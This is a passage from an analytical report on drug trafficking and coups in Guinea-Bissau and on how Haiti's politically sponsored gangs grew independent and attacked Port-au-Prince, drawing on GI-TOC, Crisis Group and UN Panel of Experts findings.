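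Some people in Bissau think Latin American traffickers killed Na Waie, because the bomb was more sophisticated than anything the army was known to use. Others think he and Vieira were trying to take over the trade instead of charging for protection. The army's spokesman implicated Vieira, who had reason to fear Na Waie. Nobody has stood trial. Vieira's death was almost certainly revenge for the bombing, but the link between the bombing and cocaine is a guess based on timing and motive.

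On April 1, 2010, mutinous soldiers replaced the army chief with his deputy, António Indjai, and put the prime minister, Carlos Gomes Júnior, under house arrest. They also collected Bubo Na Tchuto, a former navy chief, from the UN's offices in Bissau. Na Tchuto had fled to the Gambia after a failed coup in 2008, returned in December 2009 disguised as a fisherman, and taken refuge with the UN. He posed for photographs with UN staff before leaving with the soldiers. Protesters filled the streets until the soldiers released Gomes, but Indjai remained in command and Na Tchuto returned to the navy.

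The mutiny helped Na Tchuto, whom the United States listed as a drug kingpin, but the soldiers may not have rebelled over cocaine. A European Union mission was then trying to make the security forces smaller and more professional, and it withdrew after the mutiny. Officers who feared for their jobs would have welcomed its withdrawal, whether or not they had ever protected cocaine shipments.

Similar fears preceded the coup of April 2012. The government had listed 200 officers for retirement, and about 270 Angolan military advisers had come to help with reform. Gomes had won just under half the vote in the first round of a presidential election. Soldiers seized power before the second round, saying the Angolans were a danger.

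This was the so-called "cocaine coup". GI-TOC writes in its summary that competition for the cocaine market clearly motivated the coup. In its detailed account, it more cautiously describes this competition as "reportedly" an important contributing factor and lists the arrival of the Angolans as another. There were reports of more drug flights afterward, including landings on a paved road and on an airstrip that Indjai controlled. If these reports are accurate, they are good evidence of how officers used their power, but weaker evidence of why they took it.

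### The American sting

Indjai's junta was short of money because foreign governments had cut off aid and imposed sanctions, which made its members easier to trap. From the summer of 2012, according to the US Justice Department, Na Tchuto and two associates held a series of recorded meetings with informants for the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), who posed as representatives of Colombia's FARC guerrillas. The informants proposed to ship cocaine through Guinea-Bissau and asked for weapons. Prosecutors said Na Tchuto told the informants that the time was right because of the recent coup.

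Two other men traveled to Colombia and negotiated with informants posing as traffickers. The two men said Indjai would accept 13 percent of the shipment as a transit fee instead of cash. They also had a contact in Amsterdam to receive money. Officers who had guarded other people's cocaine were evidently now trying to sell it themselves, though they knew less about selling it than guarding it.

The US Justice Department's *Two Members Of International Narcotics Trafficking Conspiracy Plead Guilty* (2014) reports that on April 2, 2013, agents arrested Na Tchuto's associates, Tchamy Yala and Papis Djeme, on a DEA-controlled vessel in international waters. Agents caught Na Tchuto in the same operation. Two days later the DEA (2013) announced charges against five men, including the pair who had gone to Colombia. Indjai had stayed ashore. He became suspicious at the last minute, and some officers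 reportedly told him he was too senior to collect a payment at sea.

US prosecutors also charged Indjai, alleging that he had agreed to help the supposed guerrillas obtain weapons and move cocaine. The UN's representative in Bissau, José Ramos-Horta, thought that removing Indjai might destabilize the country as it prepared for elections. At Ramos-Horta's request, the US ambassador said that nobody would arrest the general if he stayed in Guinea-Bissau. A newly elected government dismissed Indjai in September 2014. The United States issued an international warrant for him in 2021, but he had not faced trial and the charges remained unproven.

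Na Tchuto pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. Pierson and Raymond (2016), in *Guinea Bissau's ex-navy chief sentenced in prison in U.S. drug case*, report that he received four years, most of which he had already served. Yala received five years and Djeme six and a half. Their guilty pleas and the recordings are the best evidence that senior military men were willing to traffic cocaine. But the DEA invented the proposed shipment, so we can't learn from the case how much real cocaine they handled.

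The arrests frightened people. A European ambassador told the journalist Loewenstein, who was reporting for the *Guardian*, that smugglers had once driven around openly in expensive cars but now thought American drones were flying overhead. There is no evidence of such drones. GI-TOC considers the sting probably the most effective outside intervention against the trade, but points out that trafficking was already in decline and that much of it moved to Guinea and Sierra Leone. The protection network also survived, and civilians took a larger part in it.

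### Convictions and acquittals, 2019 to 2025

For several years the police made no large seizures, and some observers concluded that traffickers had abandoned the country. In March 2019, officers found 789 kilograms of cocaine hidden in the bottom of a refrigerated truck. A magistrate had reportedly tried to make them release the truck before they searched it. In September they seized 1,869 kilograms, a record at the time. GI-TOC cites Colombian police investigations and press reports tying that shipment to Colombia's Clan del Golfo.

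In March 2020, a court in Bissau convicted the businessman Braima Seidi Bá in his absence, and eleven accomplices, over the September shipment. Many foreign officials saw the seizures and severe sentences as a new beginning. But by then Umaro Sissoco Embaló had become president with the army's support after a disputed election. Officials seized only about 7 kilograms of cocaine in 2020 and 10 in 2021. In June 2022, the Supreme Court acquitted Bá and another alleged organizer, Ricardo Monje. Seven of its judges had recently been appointed in a process that allegedly broke the rules, and its president was close to Embaló. These facts are reasons to suspect the acquittals, but they don't prove that Embaló ordered them or that Bá was guilty.

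Small seizures don't necessarily mean that little cocaine is passing through. In October 2021, authorities intercepted a vessel off Senegal carrying 2,026 kilograms of cocaine that investigators believed was bound for Guinea-Bissau. In *Les signaux d’alerte de l’Afrique de l’Ouest* (2022), the criminologist Mark Shaw suggests that large seizures may be a sign of weakening political protection rather than of an effective state. This fits the large seizures of 2019, when a split in the ruling party had paralyzed the government. But weaker protection leads to seizures only if some police are willing to act, and the Judicial Police often had been. GI-TOC says observers call them an "island of integrity".

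The largest seizure came on September 7, 2024, when police found 2.63 metric tons of cocaine on a Gulfstream jet from Venezuela, according to Newsday. The DEA and other US agencies helped. In January 2025 a court sentenced the five men on board to 17 years each, and in April the government sent four of them to the United States to face another trial, Reuters reports. Embaló told reporters that the country lacked a high-security prison and that he wanted to show it was "no longer a narco-state", according to The Gambia Journal.

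The handover was a change from 2007, when the government let two Colombians fly home. But all five convicted men were foreigners, and none belonged to the local network that usually receives and guards shipments. GI-TOC cites eyewitness reports that Tcherno Bari, the former head of Embaló's presidential guard, helped unload cocaine from a private plane at the same airport in December 2023. It notes that Embaló dismissed him soon afterward without giving a reason. In June 2025 soldiers raided Bari's house, and he then stayed at army headquarters without being charged. Media reports that he had documents implicating the president in drug trafficking remain unconfirmed. In July, fishermen found the body of Bari's brother, who had also served in the guard.

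That same month a well-known local trafficker, with help from soldiers, reportedly stole about 600 kilograms of cocaine from Colombians. One of the Colombians was shot in the leg. As the thief quickly sold the cocaine, the wholesale price in Bissau fell from between €10,000 and €16,000 a kilogram to €7,000. Similar thefts had driven the Colombians away almost two decades earlier.

### Was cocaine the cause, and is this a "narco-state"?

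Shaw gives the best-known explanation of how the trade and the violence are connected, and GI-TOC draws heavily on his research. He argues that each member of what he calls the "elite protection network" wants a larger share of the trade, and that those with guns are tempted to take over all of it. GI-TOC adds that cocaine money also holds the network together, so violence becomes more likely when the money runs short. Miguel Trovoada, the head of the UN mission in Bissau, likewise told Loewenstein that the desire to control the trade had made the country unstable.

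The killings of 2009 fit this explanation well because they followed the Colombians' departure, but the years after the 2012 coup fit less well. Sanctions, the American sting and a collapse in cashew prices all reduced the officers' income, yet the officers turned to timber rather than killing one another. The army's leaders gave them unofficial logging concessions in place of pay, and timber exports to China reached 98,000 tons in 2014, equivalent to about 255,000 trees. The army also stayed out of politics from 2014 to 2020, while cocaine was probably still passing through the country. If the same trade can explain both peace and violence, we need to know when the theory predicts each.

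Other researchers begin with the army's rivalries and the country's weak politics. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, argues in allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Coup* that soldiers intervene when elections make the future uncertain, as they did in 2003 and 2012. *Advancing Stability and Reconciliation in Guinea-Bissau* describes traffickers as exploiting existing volatility, but also worsening it. The order of events supports this view, because leaders had fought a civil war after a scandal over weapons sales, and soldiers had overthrown a president in 2003, before the cocaine trade reached its height. Cocaine was one of several sources of income for these officers.

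Control of the small, badly paid army was valuable to rival factions partly because its commanders could sell access to runways, ports and forests. Cocaine was often the most profitable thing to let through. Without the drug trade, the army would probably have kept intervening in politics, but its leaders would have had less to fight over and less money to keep followers. A successful campaign against cocaine might therefore make coups less rewarding without ending them.

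A state can protect traffickers even if they don't cause its coups, so whether Guinea-Bissau is a "narco-state" is a separate question. Journalists and some UN and US officials have called it one since the 2000s. Carmelita Pires, the former justice minister, disputed the label, telling Loewenstein that the country doesn't produce drugs and that its people can't afford to consume them. This is true, but the charge was always that its leaders protected the trade. GI-TOC objects, more convincingly, that the label wrongly suggests widespread involvement, when most citizens receive almost nothing from cocaine.

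The term can also mislead by suggesting that drug lords took over a working state. Many of Guinea-Bissau's institutions barely functioned before the traffickers came, and the traffickers never commanded the army, which robbed them. In a dissertation based on fieldwork and court rulings, Pereira finds that trafficking has not taken over the state and doesn't influence most of its structures. He still thinks the term can apply under a broader definition, because relationships with traffickers shape how top officials compete for power. That seems right, since the army, the prosecutors and at times the presidency shielded a trade they were supposed to stop.

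### The coup of November 2025

By the 2020s, leaders were routinely accusing their enemies of drug trafficking. On February 1, 2022, gunmen attacked the government palace in Bissau for five hours, and eleven people died. Embaló said within hours that some of the attackers were already under investigation for trafficking, and the authorities arrested Na Tchuto, who had returned from prison in the United States. But GI-TOC's sources suspected separatists from Casamance, who were angry that Embaló had let Senegalese troops pursue them across the border. Others thought the government had staged the attack to win support, and the public evidence didn't settle who was responsible.

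The case of Malam Bacai Sanhá Jr., the son of a former president, is better evidence of a drug-financed plot, although the drug was heroin rather than cocaine and he never became president. A US court sentenced him in March 2024 to more than six and a half years in prison for his part in the trafficking conspiracy. According to VOA's *Son of Late President of Guinea-Bissau Sentenced in US on Drug Charges*, the Justice Department said he planned to use the profits to finance a coup, become president and set up a "drugs regime".

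Politicians also needed money for the elections on November 23, 2025. Candidates who officially had little of it held rallies with costly lighting and drove around Bissau in convoys of SUVs. Lucia Bird, who wrote GI-TOC's 2022 report, told DW that cocaine money had gone into the campaign, as it had into earlier ones. Both Embaló and his main opponent, Fernando Dias, declared victory. On November 26, a day before the results were due, a group of officers seized power. General Horta Inta-a (also written N'Tam) became transitional president.

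The officers said in their first broadcast that they had acted to stop a plot by politicians and "a well-known drug lord", Responsible Statecraft reports. Semafor's *Timing of Guinea-Bissau coup raises key questions* (2025) was skeptical because the takeover stopped the announcement of the election results. In August, GI-TOC had described the cocaine market as booming, so a shortage of drug money was not an obvious cause, though one major trafficker who financed politicians was reportedly broke. Ben Hammou's explanation fits better because, as in 2012, soldiers intervened in the middle of a contested election.

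Many people suspected that Embaló had arranged his own overthrow. Pires told DW that there were signs Dias had won by a wide margin and that Embaló wanted to stop the result. IntelliNews' *Who orchestrated* reports that Senegal's prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, also doubted the official story, and that civil society groups in Guinea-Bissau accused Embaló of planning to return. Embaló had been the first to announce his removal, and the officers who removed him were reputed to be his allies.

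The junta's later behavior makes this theory less convincing, at least as a plan to bring Embaló back. He went into exile in Morocco and intended to run in the new presidential election, which the junta had scheduled for December 6, 2026. Shortly before he was due to fly home in October, the junta barred him from the country, citing national security and public order, according to Polity's *Guinea-Bissau military leaders bar ousted president's return* (2026). The officers could have acted for Embaló in 2025 and then decided to keep power, or they could have been acting for themselves from the start.

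The junta had promised to hand power back to civilians within a year. In August 2026 it held a referendum in which voters approved greater powers for the president and a smaller parliament. Radio France Internationale, in allAfrica's *La transition militaire se prolonge un an après le putsch* (2026), describes a crackdown on political parties and civil society. On November 26, 2026, the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a postponed the presidential and legislative elections until November 26, 2028. Sambu (2026), in *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*, reports that Inta-a's decree cited a lack of the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote.

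## Haiti, 1995 to 2023: gangs armed by politicians become independent of them

Unlike Guinea-Bissau, where the army protected cocaine shipments and overthrew governments, Haiti had no army for most of the period in which its gangs grew. Soldiers ousted President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991. After returning to office, he disbanded the armed forces in 1995 to prevent another coup. He also outlawed paramilitary groups and founded the Haitian National Police, which had to enforce the law alone. Many discharged soldiers joined armed groups, some of which took part in the rebellion that drove Aristide out in 2004.

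### Votes, guards and the UN raids

Haitian politicians had long kept armed men outside the army. François Duvalier, the dictator who ruled from 1957 to 1971, won his election with the help of paid thugs, then made them into a militia, the Tonton Macoutes, which soon outnumbered the soldiers. Today's gangs descend from smaller groups that supported Aristide's party, Fanmi Lavalas. Two publications by the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization in Brussels, differ on when they began. *Haïti : démanteler l’alliance meurtrière des gangs* (2025) gives the late 1990s, while *New Gang Battle Lines Scar Haiti as Political Deadlock Persists* (2022) gives Aristide's second presidency, from 2001 to 2004.

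At election time, members of such a group, called a *baz* or "base", could let a candidate campaign in a crowded slum, bring out his voters, and destroy the ballot boxes if he was losing. In return, politicians supplied minor government jobs and generators for street lights, and later money and guns. Other parties copied Lavalas, and business owners hired the same men to guard their premises or sabotage competitors.

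After Aristide fell, his supporters took up arms to demand his return. A UN peacekeeping mission, MINUSTAH, arrived in 2004 and fought the gangs in Cité Soleil, a large slum beside the capital's port. On December 22, 2006, UN troops and Haitian police attacked the compound of a gang leader known as Belony. *Haiti* (Dziedzic and Perito, 2008), a study for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), says they had arrested the principal gang leaders by February 2007. USIP's *Gangs of Port-au-Prince* says the attackers arrested Belony, but LatinNews' *HAITI* (2007) reported that he had escaped with many of his gunmen to the Artibonite valley, north of the capital.

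Dziedzic and Perito found that Haitians viewed the campaign very favorably. But residents of Cité Soleil told the news agency IPS that the raids had killed, wounded or jailed scores of people who had nothing to do with gangs. UN troops fired 22,000 bullets in a few hours during one operation in July 2005. Edmond Mulet, the head of the mission, conceded that it had to do more to protect bystanders (Buncombe 2007, *Civilians Caught in Crossfire During Port-au-Prince Raids*). Gangs had terrorized the whole city, so many people outside the slum could be grateful for raids that did not endanger them.

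The raids removed gang leaders but left in place the people who had armed, funded and protected them. Soon afterward, a community leader in Cité Soleil told Crisis Group that if life there did not improve, the gangs "will be back". Most gang members had kept their guns, and no program succeeded in helping them find other work.

The improvement lasted several years, but nobody can say exactly when it ended. The 2010 earthquake scattered families and broke up older gangs, and more predatory ones replaced them. From 2016, the police were shut out of more and more areas. MINUSTAH left in 2017, and a smaller UN police mission left in 2019. Peacekeepers had accidentally introduced a cholera epidemic that killed thousands of people, and had sexually abused women and girls, so many Haitians were glad to see them go.

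### Presidents, senators and importers as patrons

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2023) gives the fullest account of who paid the gangs. The Panel, four investigators working for the Security Council's sanctions committee, relied heavily on confidential interviews, so its findings about individuals are serious allegations, most of which no court has tested.

The most prominent politician named is Michel Martelly, president from 2011 to 2016. Sources told the Panel that he had created a gang called Base 257 and had it armed to keep protesters out of Pétion-Ville, a wealthy suburb. They also said he had given money or guns to several other gangs, sometimes through intermediaries. A leader of the Grand Ravine gang said in a video that Martelly had given a police rifle to the gang leader's predecessor, and that he himself had recovered it after the predecessor was murdered.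 The gang could still use the rifle after Martelly left office.

Prophane Victor's case shows how a patron could lose control of a gang. In 2016, according to the Panel, he armed young men in the Artibonite to secure his election to parliament. They became Gran Grif, the largest gang in the region. In 2020 they broke with him over promises he hadn't kept. Victor then backed rival gangs and self-defense groups, which put more armed men into the area without restoring his control of Gran Grif.

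Corruption gave politicians another reason to hire gangs. Venezuela had lent Haiti money for development through Petrocaribe, an oil-financing program. Haitian investigators found that officials had questionable grounds for approving about 92 percent of $1.74 billion in project spending, and that hardly any of the projects were built. Protests over fuel prices and the missing money began in July 2018 and lasted two years.

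From November 13 to 19, 2018, gangs massacred residents of La Saline, a poor neighborhood where opposition to President Jovenel Moïse was strong. Haitian investigators implicated a former mayor of Port-au-Prince, a former director general of the interior ministry and a former coordinator of the president's security unit. The US Treasury later sanctioned two of them. Investigators also accused Jimmy Chérizier, known as "Barbecue", who belonged to a special police unit until that year and had led a gang for several months while still serving. Crisis Group reports that gangs killed at least 240 people in total in this massacre and two later ones, in Bel-Air and Cité Soleil. Moïse and his allies denied any involvement.

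In June 2020 Chérizier and eight other gang leaders formed an alliance, the G9. Moïse's disarmament commission had encouraged gang leaders to unite, its spokesman admitted, because it expected one coalition to be easier to negotiate with than dozens of gangs. The leaders had discussed an alliance since 2018 and might have formed one anyway. Like MAS in Colombia, the G9 let armed rivals pool their strength, so they could fight the government as well as one another. The G9 immediately attacked gangs that refused to join. Those gangs formed a looser alliance, Gpèp, under Gabriel Jean Pierre, known as "Ti Gabriel". Gpèp coordinated its members' fighting but left each leader to run his own criminal business.

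### Ransoms, tolls and rifles

Gangs that expected to fight for years needed more money than politicians supplied around elections, and kidnapping was one source. Police and UN figures show 664 victims in 2021, 1,359 in 2022 and 1,082 in the first half of 2023. Human rights organizations counted more than 1,200 in 2021, so the official figures may have missed nearly half of that year's cases. Many families didn't report a kidnapping because they feared publicity or distrusted the police.

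Kidnapping became an organized trade. A gang could seize someone in one district and pay another gang a commission to hold the victim and negotiate the ransom, which made it harder for police to find either group. According to the Panel, families of modest means paid $2,000 to $3,000, middle-class families $6,000 to $10,000, and the richest up to $500,000. A semi-automatic rifle sold in Haiti for $5,000 to $8,000, so the ransom from one middle-class family could buy a rifle.

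Roads gave the gangs a steadier income. In mid-2021 gangs seized a stretch of the highway connecting the capital to southern Haiti, and later they took parts of the other main roads. They charged $1,000 to $3,000 to release a hijacked truck. On the northern route, a bus drivers' association agreed to pay one gang nearly $2 million a year. Gangs also billed residents for water and electricity, even when none was supplied. Crisis Group reports that by 2025, Haiti's finance minister estimated that illegal charges on cargo from the Dominican Republic alone brought gangs $60 million to $75 million a year.

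The capital's ports were especially valuable because imports made up about 70 percent of the goods sold in Haiti's formal economy. The G9 controlled the area around the main port and could tax trucks as they left, so it didn't need to run the port itself. At Varreux, the country's largest fuel terminal, gangs took 15 gallons from each truck that entered and 200,000 gourdes, roughly $1,400, from each one that left.

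Men who had once hired gangs now had to pay these charges too. The Panel says it has evidence that Reynold Deeb, an executive of the importer Deka Group, paid a gang leader in 2017 to help his business at a port. It also says that during a national shutdown in 2019 he bribed members of parliament, who paid gangs to disperse demonstrators so that his goods could pass. By 2023, Deeb and other large importers were paying the gangs just to let their trucks through. His earlier payments had been for an advantage over other people, but now everyone who used the road had to pay, much as Tilly's merchants paid their prince.

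The guns came mostly from the United States. A rifle that cost $500 to $700 there sold for about $2,500 in the Dominican Republic and two or three times as much in Haiti. At those prices, smugglers could profit from a few guns hidden among second-hand goods on a ship from Miami. The Panel calls this "ant trafficking", and it is hard to stop because each seizure catches only a few guns. From January 2020 to July 2023, US customs officers intercepted 59 guns on their way to Haiti. Estimates of civilian-held guns in Haiti, most of them illegal, ranged from 291,000 in 2018 to 600,000 in 2022. The UN embargo of October 2022 covered only people on its sanctions list, and for at least ten months Chérizier was the only person on it. Guns were still arriving largely from the United States in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch.

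### A few thousand gunmen and a few thousand police

The gangs in and around the capital had only about 3,000 members in total, based on the Panel's 2023 profiles. The G9 had more than 1,000, and its smaller allies a little over 200. On the other side, Kraze Barye had about 600, 5 Segond and Grand Ravine about 300 each, and Ti Gabriel's gang and Canaan about 200 each. Other groups made up the rest. These figures are rough because they come from interviews with analysts, officials and residents. The gangs also used many children as lookouts and guards.

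Haiti officially had 14,087 police officers in June 2023, but that total included firefighters, the coastguard and many officers who had deserted, left the country or become bodyguards. The Panel thought only about 4,000 were available for 12-hour shifts across a country of more than eleven million people. A gang could gather 300 men in alleys that they knew well and that were too narrow for vehicles, behind walls they had built across the streets. The gangs now had more firepower than the police, who also had to guard everything else.

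Some police officers also worked for the gangs. One expert who spoke to Crisis Group in 2022 estimated that about 40 percent of the police had direct or indirect links to gangs. Many of these links arose because officers lived in neighborhoods that gangs ruled, where they faced a form of *plata o plomo* and could be killed for refusing to cooperate.

The courts offered little support. In August 2023 Haiti's prisons held 11,816 people, of whom only 1,892 had been convicted. The 5 Segond gang had seized the capital's main courthouse in June 2022 and still held it more than a year later.

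### Moïse's assassination and the fuel blockades

Gunmen killed President Moïse at his home on July 7, 2021. Police quickly arrested more than 40 suspects, but two years later the Haitian investigation had made no apparent progress. Ariel Henry became interim prime minister with the backing of foreign diplomats. He had never won a national election, and a coalition of more than 180 parties and civic groups disputed his right to govern.

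On October 17, 2021, Chérizier's men opened fire near a ceremony for Jean-Jacques Dessalines, a founder of Haiti. Henry fled, and Chérizier laid the wreath himself. His men then blocked the Varreux fuel terminal for almost a month while he demanded Henry's resignation. Henry stayed, but his government negotiated with the G9 to restore fuel deliveries and never published the terms. The blockade was violent lobbying in Lessing's sense, although it relied more on a fuel shortage than on killings. The G9 blocked the terminal again from mid-September to early November 2022.

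Haiti had held no national or local elections since 2016. By mid-2022 the lower house was empty, two-thirds of the Senate seats were vacant and the Supreme Court was not functioning. The last senators' terms expired in January 2023, leaving the country without a single elected official. Officeholders' terms had ended while politicians argued about how to replace them, so the offices emptied without anyone seizing them. Sources told Crisis Group that gang leaders wanted to control populous districts before the next election so that they could sell votes to the candidates.

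The Panel reported that gangs controlled or strongly influenced 80 percent of the Port-au-Prince area by August 2023. That figure includes both strongholds, where a gang ruled directly, and surrounding areas where its hold was looser. Gangs also entered the remaining 20 percent to rob and kidnap. The G9 and Gpèp fought each other for most of this territory. In July 2022, ten days of fighting in Cité Soleil killed at least 300 people.

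### Bwa Kale

On April 24, 2023, police in the Canapé-Vert neighborhood arrested 14 members of a gang whose leader had just died. A crowd took the prisoners from the officers, then lynched and burned them. Similar killings spread across the country under the name Bwa Kale, Haitian Creole for "peeled wood". By July, vigilantes had killed 479 alleged gang members, 409 of them in the department that includes the capital. They also killed people who had no connection to gangs.

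Many Haitians saw Bwa Kale as the first thing that had frightened the gangs. The Panel credits it with a fall in kidnappings from 211 in March to 122 in April. This is doubtful, because the movement began with only six days of April left, and kidnappings had already fallen from 264 in February. They rose again to 153 in May and 169 in June, while the movement was spreading. There is better evidence of an effect on 5 Segond, which had trouble recruiting and moved some of its kidnapping to other districts, though police raids on its base also contributed.

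Vigilantes usually kept the guns of the people they killed. During the first four days, they killed about 150 alleged gang members, but police recovered only five rifles and three pistols. Some self-defense groups charged residents a monthly fee, and others accepted help from one gang against another. At least two of the capital's gangs had begun as self-defense groups. ACLED (2026), an organization that tracks political violence, observed that by 2026 vigilantes had become integral to Haiti's response to the gangs.

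### When did the patrons lose control?

Crisis Group says the gangs became more independent after Moïse's assassination. They took advantage of the struggle to succeed him, gained territory and weapons, and then stopped obeying their old protectors or demanded more money from them. The Miami Herald quotes Crisis Group's conclusion that gangs turned from "tools in the hands of the most powerful" into "overlords of the country". Crisis Group cites an interview with a Haitian politician for the claim that gang leaders stopped obeying, and politicians have good reason to say they no longer control the gangs. In 2022, Crisis Group was more cautious. It described relations as "subtly shifting" and said gangs still relied on businessmen for money and on politicians for protection from arrest.

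The Centre d'analyse et de recherche en droits de l'homme, a Haitian rights group, dates the country's "lost territories" from June 1, 2021, when gangs attacked Martissant, the district on the road south. The date marks a loss of land rather than a break with the gangs' patrons. Moïse was assassinated five weeks later, so his death can't have started the gangs' expansion, though it probably sped it up.

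In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts doubted that the break was complete. It agreed that gangs were becoming more autonomous, and attributed this to their new income, foreign sanctions on their backers and the lack of elections. But it warned that patrons and gangs could resume working together at short notice. A politician with no election to win has little use for a gang, so a quiet period is weak evidence of how he would act during a campaign. GI-TOC's *Brokers and Patrons* (2026) goes further, treating the gangs' rise as a continuation of Haiti's old political arrangements. It argues that gang leaders want to become indispensable middlemen between the state, businesses and the people they rule, and that policies which treat them as outsiders leave their sponsors untouched. In 2025 the United States arrested two businessmen whom it accused of supporting Haitian gangs, which suggests that at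 least some ties survived.

Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate payment from obedience, because patrons could keep paying gangs long after losing the power to give them orders. That power weakened at different times for different gangs. Gran Grif had already broken with Victor in 2020, and by October 2021 the G9 could shut off the country's fuel and bargain with the government directly. The blockade doesn't prove that the G9 was independent, since politicians had used shutdowns against one another before and one of Henry's rivals could have welcomed it. The gangs' income is stronger evidence of independence, because a gang that collects tolls can replace a patron's money and has less reason to fear losing him. Cutting off the patrons' money would have hurt the gangs much more in 2016 than in 2023, which is the kind of dependence on the past that van Elteren and colleagues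 call hysteresis.

### Warnings and the request for foreign help

In July 2022 Crisis Group warned that fighting could cut the capital off from the rest of the country, and that gangs would keep growing stronger until politicians agreed on a legitimate government. More than 1,000 police officers had recently abandoned their posts. A UN fund to strengthen the police had raised less than a third of its $28 million target, although the United States had just announced another $48 million in security aid.

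In October 2022, while the fuel terminal was blocked, Henry asked the UN for a foreign force. The Security Council adopted sanctions that month but did not authorize a mission until October 2023, about two months after Kenya had offered to lead one. The first Kenyan police arrived in June 2024, twenty months after the request. Maggi (2026) describes the international response as a series of ad hoc measures that struggled to keep pace with the crisis. Meanwhile, the number of people displaced inside Haiti rose from 25,000 in June 2022 to nearly 195,000 a year later.

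One reason for the hesitation was that Haitians remembered the cholera epidemic and the abuses by peacekeepers, and many thought a foreign force would prop up an unelected prime minister. Another was that MINUSTAH's soldiers had defeated gangs but had not kept them from returning. But most Haitians the Panel met in 2023 wanted a specialized foreign force to support the police.

The long wait also gave the gangs time to prepare. After Kenya's offer, rival leaders began to discuss fighting the foreign force together, and in September 2023 Chérizier announced that the G9 and Gpèp had united as Viv Ansanm, or "Live Together". Within weeks the gangs were fighting one another again, but their leaders kept talking in a group chat, and in February 2024 they attacked the capital together.

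## Haiti, 2024 to December 2026: the gang coalition's offensive and the fight to retake Port-au-Prince

In January 2024 a Kenyan court ruled that Kenya could send police only to countries with which it had a reciprocal agreement. Prime Minister Ariel Henry flew to Nairobi in February to sign one and save the plan for a foreign police force in Haiti. On February 28, while he was abroad, Caribbean leaders announced that he had promised to hold elections by the end of August 2025, and the gangs attacked the next day.

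### From the first attacks to Henry's resignation

On Thursday, February 29, gunmen attacked police stations across Port-au-Prince and fired at the international airport. At least four police officers died. Chérizier said in a video that the gangs meant to capture the police chief and government ministers and to keep Henry from coming home. On Friday Henry signed the agreement in Nairobi.

On Saturday night gangs stormed the National Penitentiary in the center of the city. That weekend they also broke open the prison at Croix-des-Bouquets, to the northeast. More than 4,000 prisoners escaped. WarDataLab's *HAITI GANG WAR*, an anonymous timeline, puts the number at 4,700, but that figure is doubtful because the timeline also greatly overstates the size of the foreign police mission that arrived later. Ninety-nine inmates, including Colombian former soldiers charged in President Moïse's assassination,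 stayed in the penitentiary because they thought they were safer inside.

On Sunday the finance minister, standing in for Henry, declared a state of emergency and a night curfew. On Monday, March 4, gunmen attacked the airport again and fought police and soldiers there. The airport stayed closed to commercial flights until May 20. On Tuesday Henry tried to return through the Dominican Republic, which refused to let his plane land, and he went to Puerto Rico instead. The same day, Chérizier warned of civil war if Henry did not resign. Later that week gangs broke into the main port and attacked the area around the National Palace, where police drove them off. On March 11 Caribbean and American officials met in Jamaica, and Henry announced that he would step down as soon as a transitional council could replace him. He left office in late April.

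The police kept the palace, the airport and most of the wealthy hillside suburbs around Pétion-Ville, so the gangs never held the whole capital. But the gangs could choose where to attack, and the police had too few officers to guard every station, prison and ministry at once.

In 2021 Chérizier had demanded Henry's resignation while blocking the fuel terminal, and Henry had stayed. This time the gangs kept him out of the country, and foreign governments stopped supporting him. Henry had never won an election and depended heavily on those governments, so the gangs only had to show a few diplomats that he could not restore order. The gangs gained less from his departure than they might have hoped: the transitional council gave them no seats, and Kenya suspended its deployment until Haiti had a new government but did not cancel it.

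### Why rival gangs fought on the same side

The Kenyan-led force threatened every gang leader at once, as extradition had threatened every major Colombian trafficker. The Miami Herald cites Crisis Group's observation that the gangs attacked just as Kenya and Haiti were signing the final agreement, which supports the view that this shared threat prompted the attack. But Henry's absence also gave the gangs an obvious opportunity, and his opponents had just learned from the election announcement that he might stay in office for another eighteen months.

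A gang leader gave up little by joining the alliance. He could attack the police stations nearest his own territory, and he had more men for the attacks once he no longer had to defend that territory against neighboring gangs.

The physical evidence of cooperation is mixed. The UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) examines ammunition from several gangs. Groups in Kenscoff, Bel-Air and Delmas had about half their types of rifle ammunition in common, so they were probably trading it or buying from the same sellers. The 400 Mawozo gang, which controls access to two crossings on the Dominican border, had quite different ammunition.

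Viv Ansanm's gangs have also fought each other. Clashes in late 2025 weakened Les Argentins, which ran Bel-Air, and the security forces took advantage of the split to attack it. The coalition survived. A few days after operations in his base, Delmas 6, in January 2026, Chérizier met other leaders in Carrefour, a large municipality on the southwestern side of the capital. Many members of the gangs that had lost ground joined other gangs.

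Viv Ansanm first demanded Prime Minister Ariel Henry's resignation and now wants a share of power. In December 2025 the International Crisis Group reported that gangs intended to use their strength to place allies in the next government, and increasingly claimed to defend the poorest Haitians from predatory elites. They also want political recognition and an amnesty, according to Ground News' *New Report Details How Haitian Gangs Seek Political Power Through Populism*, which summarizes the same research. Some gangs have tried to back up their claim to defend the poor. The Panel found that they had paid for funerals and for the medical care of residents hurt in security operations, although they also use residents as human shields.

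### The spread beyond the capital

In November 2024 several planes came under fire as they tried to land in Port-au-Prince, and a bullet wounded a flight attendant. The United States banned commercial flights, and about 20,000 people fled the city in four days of fighting, according to GZERO Media's *UN will resume aid flights to Haiti as gangs gain ground* (2024). In October 2026 the capital again had no international flights, for the same reason.

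Over six days in December 2024, a gang murdered at least 207 people in Wharf Jérémie, a part of Cité Soleil. Many were elderly people whom the gang's leader blamed for his child's illness. JURIST's *Guatemala and Salvador forces join UN-backed mission to combat gang violence* (2025) gives a UN count of 5,350 people killed in Haiti in 2024.

In 2025 the gangs expanded mainly outside the city. Early in the year they began attacking Kenscoff, a farming commune in the hills above the capital. In late March they seized Mirebalais and Saut-d'Eau, which lie on the routes to the Dominican border, and still held both a year later. They tried repeatedly to take Lascahobas, closer to the border, but local security forces and a self-defense group stopped them. In the Artibonite, Gran Grif killed at least 34 residents in attacks on the town of Pont Sondé between November 29 and December 6.

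The UN counted 5,915 people killed in 2025, about a tenth more than JURIST's figure for 2024, but by then most of the deaths came from security operations. According to CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti*, the UN counted 5,519 people killed from March 2025 to mid-January 2026, 3,497 of them during operations by the security forces. A rising death toll, which in 2024 was a fairly good sign that the gangs were gaining, could equally mean in 2025 that the state was fighting back.

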